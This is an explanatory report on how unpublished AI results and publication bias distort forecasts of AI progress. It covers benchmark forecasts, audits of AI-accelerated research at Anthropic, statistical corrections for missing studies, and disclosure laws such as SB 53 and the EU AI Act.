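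The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, reports that the best score had reached 94% by September 2026. Only 23% of the experts had expected a score of 90% or more even by 2030. Most forecasters expected AI to reach a time horizon of three hours on METR's measure, at an 80% success rate, by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

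Differences between these experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. Despite this disagreement, most of them made the same mistake about FrontierMath. Murphy and colleagues also found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists, so a forecaster who consulted all four groups would have gained little.

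In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that AI would reach a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year. Within two months, that forecast looked too low. METR's tasks included 19 that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Cotra noted that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, could solve 14 of them at least some of the time.

Experts have also expected too much. Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of little more than two hours.

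### Did secrecy cause the errors?

Forecasters have underestimated progress on most of these benchmarks, in some cases by years. This doesn't prove that hidden results misled them, because the same pattern appears in the Metaculus questions, which resolved by mid-2023, before DeepMind's six-month embargo and much of the other secrecy described earlier.

Todd blames the forecasting errors on two mistakes unrelated to secrecy. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the previous year's faster trend would last, so Todd often guessed about halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. Todd also misread how benchmark scores rise. When scores are low, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a small gain can signal much larger ones to come. By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected both mistakes, and the forecasts improved.

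Poor questions and old data also contribute. Prieto points out that the number of papers posted in six months may depend mostly on conference deadlines, and that one Metaculus measure of computing power mainly covered supercomputers that don't run AI. In the AI Digest survey, the starting figure for revenue was out of date and should have been about $6.4 billion. Had respondents known that and predicted that revenue would triple, they would have said $19 billion, still far below the actual $30 billion, so most of the error came from underestimating growth.

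Secrecy could have affected Cotra's forecast more, because Anthropic almost certainly had some version of Opus 4.6 in January. If Cotra had started from that model's 12-hour horizon instead of the public model's five-hour horizon, two doublings would have given 48 hours instead of 20. But by March Cotra expected more than 100 hours, and reaching that figure in the original forecast would also have required assuming faster growth.

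A direct test would give experts the missing result and see whether their forecasts changed. METR did something similar with hypothetical results in a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. It asked how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029, so that two years would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. METR then asked them to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely changed, rising to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%.

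One missing result therefore accounted for most of the disagreement about speed, at least among these 18 people. But for social consequences, the experts' median probabilities of several extreme events were above 18%, while the superforecasters' were below 0.5%, and the gap remained when both groups assumed that progress had tripled in speed. Releasing more data about AI capabilities would probably not settle that disagreement.

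### The reaction to METR's assessment

Outside experts learned a lot about hidden progress at once from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which put the speed-up at about 2 times. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In April, *My picture of the present in AI* also estimated around 1.15 times, even though engineers were working 1.6 times as fast.

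METR's figure covers every cause of faster progress, so it isn't quite comparable with Greenblatt's if Greenblatt's counts only the help researchers get from AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, as METR guessed, AI alone would make progress about 1.8 times as fast, which is still well above Greenblatt's range. But METR also said an overall figure of 1.3 wouldn't have surprised it, so its assessment doesn't prove Greenblatt wrong.

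The METR report sharply changed other experts' views. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) judged it much more likely than before that AI would soon automate all AI research. Cotra considered the report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years, even without having seen the redacted evidence.

Mowshowitz had not expected so many people to be surprised. Insiders had been "shouting from the rooftops" that what they knew was alarming, and six weeks earlier Anthropic had already reported a speed-up of 1.5 times or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz concluded that anyone who substantially changed their views in November had made a mistake before then.

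Much of the news was already public, and anyone who had accepted the figure of 1.5 needed to change their view only slightly. But it can be reasonable to react mildly to a company's claim and strongly to an outsider's confirmation. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI has greatly sped up Anthropic's research. The company would probably say so if it were true (90%), but it might also say so if it were false (60%), since the claim impresses investors. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the reader's estimate should rise to 27%. If METR would report a large speed-up 80% of the time when there was one and 10% of the time when there wasn't, the likelihood ratio of its report is 8, and the estimate should rise from 27% to 75%.

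A ratio of 8 may be too high, because METR's evidence came from Anthropic. If the company's internal scores exaggerate its progress, METR's estimate probably does too. Cotra, Davidson and Mowshowitz were responding to the same redacted report, so their agreement about its importance adds little evidence that the speed-up is real.

### How far to trust insiders

AI company leaders have a better recent record than most outsiders. Todd found that they had been slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months, while nearly everyone else had been too pessimistic. A forecaster who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

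This might be because the leaders had seen unreleased results. But people who always predict fast progress, whether from enthusiasm or to attract investment, will look well informed whenever progress is fast. A period of slow progress would be a better test, and the last 18 months didn't include one. A more specific prediction is now nearing its deadline. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research tried to make this prediction precise enough to check, and was sceptical of it.

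Insiders are less reliable when they estimate how much AI helps them. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that heavy users among its staff estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 sped them up by a median of 2 times and a mean of more than 3 times. Hjalmar Wijk, quoted by the LessWrong user wunan, suspected that these numbers were inflated. In its May review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. Its reasons included the sample size, Anthropic's framing of the survey, and earlier research showing that people answer such questions badly.

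Part of the problem is that people think about speed when the value of their work matters more. In a survey of AI use published in May by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. If the same ratio applied to the Anthropic staff who later reported a speed-up of about 12 times, their work would be roughly 6 to 8 times as valuable. Nobody has checked whether the ratio holds for such large speed-ups.

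Better measurements of how much AI raises productivity could lead experts who disagree to revise their forecasts. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the author says they will expect advanced AI substantially sooner if the true productivity gain is much higher than they thought, and guesses that some people at Anthropic would expect it later if the gain is low.

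Output figures are harder to exaggerate than impressions, but they also need interpreting. Thomas Kwa of METR used Anthropic's published figures on how much code its staff produce to estimate how much AI helps them, and some colleagues disagreed with the result. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time writing code, and AI speeds up only that half. Even if coding became instantaneous, they could at most double their output of useful code, because the other work on each project would take as long as before. If output rises well beyond that, either AI is also helping with the other work or much of the extra code has little value.

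A forecaster also has to ask whether an insider's interests favor a higher or lower estimate. Investors like to hear that AI is speeding up a company's research. But Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at twice the normal speed, so the company had a reason to keep its August estimate of the speedup below 2, as its public report did. Lowering every claim from Anthropic would therefore have made that estimate worse.

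Statements deserve more weight if the speaker would face consequences for making false ones. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Investors can sue over misleading statements in such a filing, so this statement is better evidence than a remark in an interview, although some investors may have welcomed the news.

Insiders who can't show their evidence can still make predictions that others can check later. An Anthropic employee could have said in January 2026 that a public model would reach a ten-hour time horizon by March, without revealing how. One correct prediction could be luck, but a series of them, published in advance along with any that failed, would give outsiders a reason to trust that employee's next claim.

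## Correcting for missing results with statistics alone

Medical researchers and social scientists have dealt with missing studies for decades. They average the results of published studies in a meta-analysis, and they have devised ways to correct that average for unpublished ones. Many of these methods need only the published studies, which makes them attractive in AI research, where nobody keeps a register of attempted experiments.

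Most statistical corrections for missing results use two numbers from each study. One is an estimate of an effect, such as how much faster programmers work with an AI tool. The other is the standard error, which measures how far chance would typically move that estimate. The estimate divided by its standard error is the z-score. Researchers usually call a result significant if its z-score is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which would happen 5% of the time if there were no effect.

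### How many failures would it take?

In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal proposed calculating how many hidden failures it would take to overturn a published finding. If k studies have z-scores that add up to S, their combined z-score is S/√k. Adding N hidden studies that average zero leaves S unchanged and lowers the combined score to S/√(k + N). That score falls to 1.645, the threshold for a test in one direction, when

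N = S²/2.71 − k

Suppose ten papers report that a training trick helps, with an average z-score of 2.06. S is then 20.6 and N is 147. A useless trick could produce the same ten results. One test in 20 would pass the threshold by luck, and the lucky tests would have an average z-score of about 2.06, so 200 tests would produce about ten successes and 190 failures. Where small tests are easy to run, 190 failures across a whole field are plausible, so an N of 147 unpublished failures is not reassuring, even though it sounds like a lot for ten papers.

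The formula also assumes that the hidden studies average zero. If researchers publish only the lucky results, the hidden ones average slightly below zero (−0.11 in this example), and about 60 of them would be enough to overturn the finding. *Modelling publication bias and p-hacking* (2019) lists this count, known as the fail-safe N, among the famous approaches to publication bias. The fail-safe N doesn't estimate the size of the effect, which is usually what a forecaster wants to know.

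### Reweighting a count of successes

A selection model estimates results together with the probability that each kind of result is published. In the simplest case, results are either positive or null. Suppose a literature contains 90 positive results and 10 null ones, and a null result is one fifth as likely to be published as a positive one. If researchers published all their positive results, they got 50 null results and published 10 of them. The corrected share of positive results is 90 / (90 + 50), or about 64%, instead of 90%.

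| Chance of publishing a null result, compared with a positive one | Null results for every 90 positive ones | Corrected share of positives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10 | 90% |
| One half | 20 | 82% |
| One fifth | 50 | 64% |
| One tenth | 100 | 47% |
| One thirtieth | 300 | 23% |

The share of positive results stays the same if some positive results are missing too. If researchers published half of their positive results and a tenth of their null ones, they had 180 positive results and 100 null ones. The share is still 64%, but they made 280 attempts instead of 140. A forecaster who knows the ratio between the two publication rates can therefore work out the success rate but not the number of attempts.

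The estimate also depends heavily on ten papers, so it is sensitive to chance. Even if a forecaster knew the ratio was exactly one fifth, the 95% confidence interval for the share of positives would run from about 48% to 80%.

A forecaster usually doesn't know the ratio and can't work it out from the count, because every row of the table fits the same 90 successes and 10 null results. A field where 90% of experiments succeed and researchers publish everything has the same mix of published results as one where 23% succeed and null results are 30 times less likely than successes to be published.

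One way out is to assume how often studies ought to succeed. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, used a language model to classify 101,475 articles from 156 political science journals. Among the articles that used statistics, 94% had abstracts reporting a significant result, and fewer than 2% had abstracts reporting only null results. To judge how strong the filter must be, they assumed that 75% of the hypotheses researchers test are true, that a test detects a true effect 25% of the time (its statistical power), and that 5% of tests of a false hypothesis come out significant anyway. The share of tests that should be significant is then

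0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.20

With five main tests per study, they calculated that a study in which all five failed had about a 4% chance of being published with an abstract that mentioned a null result. Across a range of assumptions, they found that significant results were roughly 10 to 100 times as likely as null ones to enter the record. This ratio reflects every filter on results, including authors giving up on a null result or leaving it out of the abstract.

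The same reasoning can estimate how likely null results are to be published relative to positive ones, given that 90% of published results are positive and 10% are null, but the answer depends on the assumed power. If power is 25% and 20% of tests come out positive, null results must be about one thirty-sixth as likely to be published. If power is 80% instead, 61% of tests come out positive, and the ratio is about one sixth. Someone who tried this for machine learning would have to assume how often new training ideas work, which is what they wanted to estimate.

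### Looking for gaps among the small studies

Published studies give more information about missing ones when some are more precise than others. A funnel plot shows each study as a dot, with the estimated effect on the horizontal axis and the standard error on the vertical axis, usually with the most precise studies at the top. Small studies scatter more widely than large ones but equally to both sides, so a complete literature should look like a symmetrical upside-down funnel. If small studies with disappointing results are missing, one of the bottom corners is empty.

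Egger's test replaces the judgement by eye with a fitted line:

z-score = b₀ + b₁ × (1 / standard error)

If every study measures the same effect, the expected z-score is that effect divided by the standard error, so b₀ should be zero. A b₀ clearly different from zero means the funnel is lopsided. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, show that checking whether b₀ is zero is a valid test for publication bias if the true effects are unrelated to the studies' precision, although it can't detect every kind of selection. They warn against treating the fitted line as a correction, because selective publication makes the relationship nonlinear.

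A funnel can also be lopsided for reasons other than missing results. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 16 estimates of how much AI tools help programmers. The average gain was 0.33 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.58), and Egger's test was strongly significant. But the gain was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. If the laboratory experiments were also the least precise, the funnel would be lopsided even if no results were missing.

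Trim and fill, a method by Sue Duval and Richard Tweedie, is meant to correct for missing studies by adding estimates of their results. It starts from the average of the published studies and uses the imbalance between results above and below it to estimate how many studies are missing. It then removes that many of the most extreme studies from the crowded side, recalculates the average, and repeats until the estimated number of missing studies stops changing. Finally, it restores the removed studies, adds a mirror image of each on the other side of the recalculated average, and averages them all.

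This method works if the missing studies are the most extreme ones on one side of the funnel plot, and the plot would be symmetrical with them included. When the true effect differs between studies, the corrected average is biased. In the simulations in *Simulation Models for Aggregated Data Meta-Analysis* (2020), the bias grew with those differences.

Studies of AI tools differ a great deal. In Maier and colleagues' data, chance explained only 1% of the variation between estimates. Trim and fill added no studies, which Maier and colleagues took to suggest that nobody had systematically suppressed null results. That conclusion is too strong, because trim and fill is unreliable with data this varied. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) also found a significant Egger's test but no added studies, and likewise judged the risk of publication bias to be low.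 *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found the same pattern in a much larger set of studies of people working with AI, but was more careful, saying that the lack of added studies could not fully resolve the concern about publication bias.

Another approach uses the small studies to predict what a perfectly precise study would find. The precision-effect test, or PET, fits the line

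estimate = b₀ + b₁ × standard error

and gives precise studies more weight. The corrected effect is b₀, the point where the standard error reaches zero. A variant called PEESE uses the square of the standard error instead. Analysts usually start with PET and switch to PEESE if PET finds an effect, because PET tends to correct too much when the effect is real. The combined procedure is called PET-PEESE.

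Suppose precise papers find that a training method adds 1.5 points to a benchmark score, with a standard error of 0.5, while less precise papers find 4 points, with a standard error of 2. PET estimates the true gain at 0.7 points and PEESE at 1.3. Both fit the two averages exactly, so these data can't show which is better. Both estimates would be wrong if the less precise papers used smaller models, on which the method really works better.

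### Modelling the selection rule

A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect. The p-curve method uses only significant results, those with p-values below 0.05, so it needs no null results. If there is no effect, p-values are spread evenly, so a fifth of the significant ones should be below 0.01. If the effect is real and the studies have 80% power, about three quarters of them should be below 0.01. The method finds the effect size that best matches the observed mix of p-values.

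*Modelling publication bias and p-hacking* describes p-curve as a selection model with a cut-off at 0.05 and a single true effect shared by all studies. When true effects vary between studies, p-curve's estimate is too high for the literature as a whole, because studies of large effects are more likely to be significant and so are overrepresented in the results it uses.

The selection models that the statistician Larry Hedges developed from 1984 onwards use the null results too. One part of the model describes how the true effects vary between studies. The other gives each range of p-values a relative chance of publication, for example 1 for significant results and an unknown w for the rest. A computer then finds the combination that makes the published results most probable. Andrews and Kasy, in a paper that became a journal article in 2019, write the general relationship in a form equivalent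 to

share of x among published results = share of x among all results × p(x) / average p

where p(x) is the chance that a result x is published. Doubling every p(x) also doubles the average, so nothing visible changes. The published studies can therefore reveal only relative chances, just as the 90 and 10 could come from 140 attempts or 280.

The model needs standard errors to estimate the ratio. A gain of 3 points has a z-score of 3 in a study with a standard error of 1, but only 1.5 in a study with a standard error of 2. If precise and imprecise studies examine similar effects, the imprecise results should differ only in being more scattered. When results with z-scores below 1.96 are rarer than that scatter implies, the shortfall measures how strongly researchers and journals select against them. A bare count of 90 and 10 has no standard errors, so it can't be used this way.

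This correction depends on two assumptions that the data may not satisfy. True effects must be unrelated to precision, which fails if researchers plan larger studies when they expect smaller effects. Publication must also depend only on the z-score, with no separate preference for precise studies.

Andrews and Kasy have another method that avoids comparing large studies with small ones, but it needs new experiments. Suppose researchers repeat a set of published studies in the same way and report every outcome. If significance didn't affect which studies were published, results should change from significant to null as often as from null to significant. If the first change is ten times as common, significant results were ten times as likely to be published as null ones.

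The estimates vary widely between fields. In experimental economics and psychology, significant results were more than 30 times as likely to be published as null ones. In minimum wage research, the ratio was about 3 for results showing a significant loss of jobs. In research on deworming children, significant results seemed less likely than null ones to be included, though the estimate was uncertain enough to be consistent with no selection. With the 90 published successes and 10 published failures, a ratio of 3 would imply a success rate of 75%, and a ratio of 30 would imply 23%, so a forecaster can't safely use a ratio from another field.

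Selection models also struggle with p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different analyses of the same data until one is significant. This distorts the published number itself, and reweighting it doesn't correct the distortion.

### Averaging over the corrections

Each method suits a different selection rule, so an analyst who picks one is guessing at the rule. Robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA) instead averages many models, giving more weight to those that predict the data well. The full version has 36 models, according to *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026). The models differ in whether they include a real effect and whether they let the effect vary between studies. Each of the four combinations appears with nine treatments of publication bias: no bias, six selection models with different p-value cut-offs, PET, and PEESE.

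The same paper applies RoBMA to experiments on precognition, the supposed ability to sense the future. Without correction, the published experiments are overwhelming evidence for precognition, but after RoBMA's correction the evidence is roughly balanced or slightly against it.

Averaging across models doesn't help if none of them resembles the real selection rule. *Quantifying Evidential Rigor in Meta-Analytic Corpora* (2026) cautions that evidence for RoBMA's bias models does not diagnose every kind of bias. None of RoBMA's nine treatments of bias describes a company that withholds a result because it is too valuable.

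Statisticians test these corrections by simulating literatures with a known true effect, then hiding some of the studies. Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2025), in *Living Synthetic Benchmarks*, ran the main methods on four existing sets of simulations. For every method except RoBMA, a significant corrected effect had a low likelihood ratio, because the method found effects almost as often when there were none as when there were. (Bartoš helped develop RoBMA, but other researchers had designed the simulations.) The method p-uniform*, a relative of p-curve, behaved erratically when few or no null results had been published, which is when a correction matters most.

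Correction methods can rarely be tested on real literatures because the unpublished studies are usually unavailable. Research on antidepressants is an exception, since investigators recovered unpublished trials from regulators and drug companies. *External anchors reveal target-population effects hidden by published clinical-trial evidence* (Dan, Nakano and Hoshino, 2026) reports an average benefit of about 0.25 standard deviations with the unpublished trials included and 0.31 without them. From the published trials alone, PET gave 0.03 and p-curve gave 0.35, both further from 0.25 than the uncorrected 0.31.

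### Learning losses during COVID-19

Analysts who can't tell which correction to trust can apply several and see whether they agree. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (Luskova, Buliskeria and colleagues, 2026) does this for 291 estimates, from 42 studies in 15 countries, of how much schoolchildren fell behind during the pandemic. The average loss before correction was 0.14 standard deviations, or 35% of the roughly 0.40 that students normally gain in a school year.

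| Method | Estimated loss (standard deviations) | Share of a school year |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.140 | 35% |
| PEESE | 0.245 | 61% |
| Selection model with one cut-off | 0.123 | 31% |
| RoBMA | 0.118 | 30% |
| MAIVE | 0.119 | 30% |
| RTMA | 0.039 | 10% |
| Worst case | −0.021 (a gain) | −5% |

MAIVE is a version of PET-PEESE that predicts each study's standard error from its sample size. Luskova and colleagues used it because effects measured in standard deviations are mathematically tied to their own standard errors, which can make a funnel plot lopsided even without selection. RTMA assumes that researchers may have tried different analyses until they found a significant loss, so it fits a curve to the results that aren't significant losses and estimates the average from that curve.

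PEESE nearly doubled the estimated loss, even though it is meant to remove exaggeration, because it gives most weight to the largest studies, and those tended to report larger losses. The p-curve was uninformative because the median sample had 50,000 students, and at that size even modest losses produce very small p-values.

Luskova and colleagues prefer RoBMA and MAIVE, which agree almost exactly, and conclude that the loss was about 30% of a school year. They give less weight to RTMA because its curve fitted part of the data poorly. The agreement is only somewhat encouraging, because all the methods used the same 291 estimates and RoBMA includes selection models much like the one in the table. Someone who saw only the full range of estimates, from a small gain to a loss of 61% of a year, would be much less confident in the 30% figure.

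The worst-case analysis assumes that researchers favoured significant losses so strongly that these were infinitely more likely to be published than any other result. The analyst discards every significant loss and averages the remaining estimates. Here, the 41 that remained averaged a tiny gain. The test is deliberately harsh, because discarding significant losses pushes the average towards zero even if researchers published everything. If the finding had survived, no amount of this kind of selection could have explained it.

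Since the estimated loss didn't hold up under a harsher assumption, Luskova and colleagues tried milder ones. If significant losses were four times as likely to be published as other results, the estimated loss was 0.068 when the analysis allowed for differences between studies, and 0.206 when it gave the largest studies most of the weight. They also calculated that a ratio of 29.6 would reduce the estimate to zero, and that a ratio of 8.3 would be enough for its confidence interval to reach zero.

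They call a ratio of 29.6 implausibly large. Its size alone isn't enough to rule it out, because Andrews and Kasy estimated a ratio above 30 in psychology. The number of missing studies it implies is a better argument. At that ratio, the 41 published estimates would be all that appeared out of about 1,200, even if researchers had published every significant loss. With about seven estimates per study, roughly 170 studies would be missing, in addition to the 42 that are known. That is hard to believe of a literature built largely on big administrative records.

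An AI forecaster could use the same reasoning without knowing the true selection rule. They would ask how many hidden failures would change their mind and whether there could be that many, rather than how biased the literature is. Rosenthal asked nearly the same question, but this version allows for differences between studies and counts published null results.

### Which corrections carry over to AI

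Statistical corrections for missing results need many estimates of a similar effect, each with a standard error. They also need publication to have depended on statistical significance or on whether the result was positive. Most also need some unfavourable results to have been published.

Trials of AI tools come closest to meeting these conditions. Vaccaro and colleagues collected 1,955 estimates from 420 papers that compared people working with AI to people working alone, and accepted only papers with enough information to calculate a standard error. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The collection excludes preprints and unpublished work, which further filters the results.

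*LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a regularly updated meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics teaching, used RoBMA. It estimated a 27% probability that publication bias was present and a gain of 0.50 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.72. The corrected evidence is compatible with anything from no benefit to a large one.

These corrections help estimate how useful AI tools were in past experiments, but those results can be a poor guide to what current models can do. When Maier and colleagues added studies to their average in order of publication, from 2022 to 2025, the average settled at about 0.33 even though models had improved greatly. They suggest that better models may not be the main source of productivity gains. But an average that includes every earlier study would be slow to show an improvement in the latest tools.

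Studies that use machine learning in science can also supply suitable data if they report an accuracy and a sample size, because readers can calculate an approximate standard error from these. The correction described earlier for brain-disorder studies was a selection model of this kind, and its predictions had mixed success.

In principle, if 20 teams tested the same training method against the same baseline and repeated their runs, a forecaster could fit a selection model to the gains they reported. The model's cut-off should probably be a gain of zero instead of a z-score of 1.96, because a machine-learning paper usually has to show a gain over its baseline to be published and often includes no significance test.

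In practice the papers are seldom similar enough. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 2,289 reports on routing, which means sending each input to a suitable part of a model, or to one of several models or agents. The reports used 228 named benchmarks and 81 metrics, and researchers chose their own baselines. Only 25% of the reports with an experimental comparison gave repeated runs or any measure of uncertainty for their main results. Mai and colleagues couldn't combine the effects, so they counted how many reports claimed an improvement. They couldn't make a funnel plot from these counts, because it needs effect sizes.

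They looked for publication bias by comparing papers from named journals and conferences with preprints. In the named venues, 78.8% of papers reported better quality, compared with 73.5% of the preprints. After adjusting for year and type of system, the odds of reporting better quality were 1.33 times as high in the named venues (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.63). Claims of lower computing costs or faster responses did not clearly differ between the two groups. If the papers submitted to named venues resembled the preprints, those with quality gains were about 1.33 times as likely to be accepted as those without. This selection is mild, but the comparison captures only the last stage of it, because experiments that nobody wrote up are missing from both groups.

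Frontier scores don't meet the conditions. Only a few companies produce them, and each new model is meant to be better than the last, so its score isn't another estimate of the same quantity. A standard error for each score would show how precisely a benchmark had measured that model, but not whether the company had a stronger model.

Analysts normally use corrections such as trim and fill and PET-PEESE on the assumption that the missing results are the disappointing ones, so the corrections lower the estimate. If companies have withheld their best models, the estimate was already too low, and lowering it makes the error larger.

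A selection model can account for impressive results being less likely to be published, as Andrews and Kasy's estimate for worm treatments suggests. But it works by giving extra weight to published results. Ten published null results can be weighted to represent 50, but if a company publishes no score above 170, there are no results in that range to reweight. Any estimate of the company's best AI model would then depend entirely on the curve the analyst assumed. Statistics from the published record can therefore help estimate the share of attempts that succeed, if someone can justify the weighting ratio, but they can't recover the best capability reached or how fast it rises.

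| Method | Data it needs | Does AI forecasting have the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenthal's count | z-scores from repeated tests of one claim | For trials of AI tools, but seldom for training methods |
| Reweighted count of successes | Numbers of positive and null results, and a publication ratio | Often the numbers, but not the ratio |
| Funnel plot and Egger's test | Many comparable estimates with standard errors | For trials of AI tools and some machine learning in science |
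| Trim and fill | The same, with similar true effects in every study | Rarely, because the effects of AI tools vary so much |
| PET-PEESE | Estimates with standard errors, and true effects unrelated to precision | For some trials, though laboratory and workplace results differ |
| p-curve | Exact p-values for significant results, and similar true effects | For a few groups of similar trials |
| Selection models and RoBMA | Many estimates with standard errors, including some null results | For large collections of trials |
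| Worst-case analysis | Estimates with standard errors, including enough null results to average | For large collections of trials |
| Any of these, applied to frontier scores | Many comparable scores, including some of the kind that companies withhold | No |

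## Correcting with outside information: registers, audits, later disclosure and bounds

The most convincing measurements of publication bias come from fields where researchers had a list of every study, published or not. They could count the studies instead of guessing the total from the successes.

### Fields with a known denominator

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has to submit its trials to the Food and Drug Administration, along with the plans it wrote before running them. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner and colleagues (2008) searched the journals for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants that they had found in the agency's files. The agency had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published as successes, and three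 were published as failures.

Journal readers therefore saw 48 apparent successes in 51 trials (94%), when the true share was 51%. The average benefit also looked 32% larger in the journals than in the agency's files.

Knowing the number of trials would have corrected only part of this error. A reader who knew there were 74 and counted every unpublished one as a failure would have put the success rate at 48 out of 74, or 65%. That is still too high because of the 11 trials with misleading articles. The agency could identify those because each company had named its main measure of success in advance. A useful register therefore has to record both the number of attempts and what will count as success.

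*Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) used a similar list of 221 survey experiments, all of which had passed peer review to win a place in a programme that runs such experiments for researchers. About 60% of the experiments with strong results were published, compared with about 20% of those with null results. Researchers never wrote up most of the unpublished null results. Among the experiments that were written up, null results were published nearly as often as strong ones (roughly 57% against 63%).

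These figures show directly that strong results were about three times as likely to be published as null ones. A selection model would have had to estimate that ratio from the published papers.

In psychology, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared ordinary papers with registered reports, which journals accept before the results exist. According to Lee, 96% of 152 ordinary papers had positive results, but only 44% of 71 registered reports did. If selection caused the whole difference, positive results were about 31 times as likely to be published as null ones, close to the ratio Andrews and Kasy estimated for psychology by a different method. But researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt, such as when they replicate surprising studies, so some of the difference probably comes from the choice of hypotheses.

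### A register for AI

The AI equivalent would be a register in which companies enter large training runs and evaluations before they know the results. For a training run, the entry could list the start date, the planned computing power and the score the company hoped to reach. The company would later add whether the run met its target, fell short or was abandoned. For an evaluation, the entry would list the benchmark, the number of attempts per question and the number of model versions tested. Meta would have made a separate entry for each of the 27 private variants it tested on Chatbot Arena.

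A register is practical for large training runs, because they are expensive and fairly rare, but not for small experiments, since a researcher may start dozens in a day and nobody agrees on what counts as one attempt. Forecasters could therefore use a register of large runs to learn how often scaling up works, but not how often new ideas work.

Rivals would also read the register, and could benefit from knowing the size and date of a training run. A company could instead publish a cryptographic hash of each entry, a short fingerprint that reveals nothing about the entry but no longer matches if anyone changes it. Outsiders could count the entries immediately and read them a year later. Someone would still have to compare the register with the company's chip use, because a hash can't show that the list is complete.

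For evaluations, a fixed list of problems set by outsiders, such as First Proof, serves much the same purpose as a register. But readers can't tell from it how many models a company tried on the list before choosing one to report.

### What the law requires on internal models

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company counts as a frontier developer as soon as it starts such a run, but it does not have to announce the run. It must publish a report on the model only when it makes the model available to third parties other than outside evaluators. A company can therefore use a model internally indefinitely without telling the public that the model exists.

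The report itself would help a forecaster only a little, because it doesn't have to include benchmark scores, training compute or the date when staff first used the model. It must include the release date, the intended uses and, for companies with revenue above $500 million, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

The large companies must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public, but an amendment removed that requirement, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. State officials may therefore learn about an internal model long before forecasters do.

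SB 53 makes some public documents easier to interpret. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A company that redacts a required document must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the full text for five years. Readers then know that something is missing, and investigators could recover it later.

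New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Neither duty gives outsiders a list of internal models or their scores.

The European Union comes closest to a register. Its AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10²⁵ operations, so the notice can be due before training ends. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice also agree to report on the model's risks, normally before it goes on the European market. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the EU's disclosures go directly to regulators, while SB 53's reports are public. The EU rules apply mainly to models offered in Europe, so a model used only inside the company may escape them. None of these laws would give a forecaster the denominator,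 which is the total number of experiments run.

### Audits as partial access

An outside auditor can see part of what a company withholds and tell readers how far to trust the rest. METR has reviewed sections of Anthropic's February and August 2026 risk reports, with different access each time.

| Section reviewed | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the review |
|---|---|---|
| February, automated research | A private supplement, written answers and material from an earlier review | Could veto or redact it, but did neither |
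| August, misalignment | The internal version of the report only | Could veto or redact it, but did neither |
| August, automated research | The private report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information |

For its February report, Anthropic surveyed 16 staff about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The company wrote that none of them believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says that five of the 16 had first given a different answer and that Anthropic then followed up with them. Four then agreed that the model fell short, but the fifth never directly answered the question.

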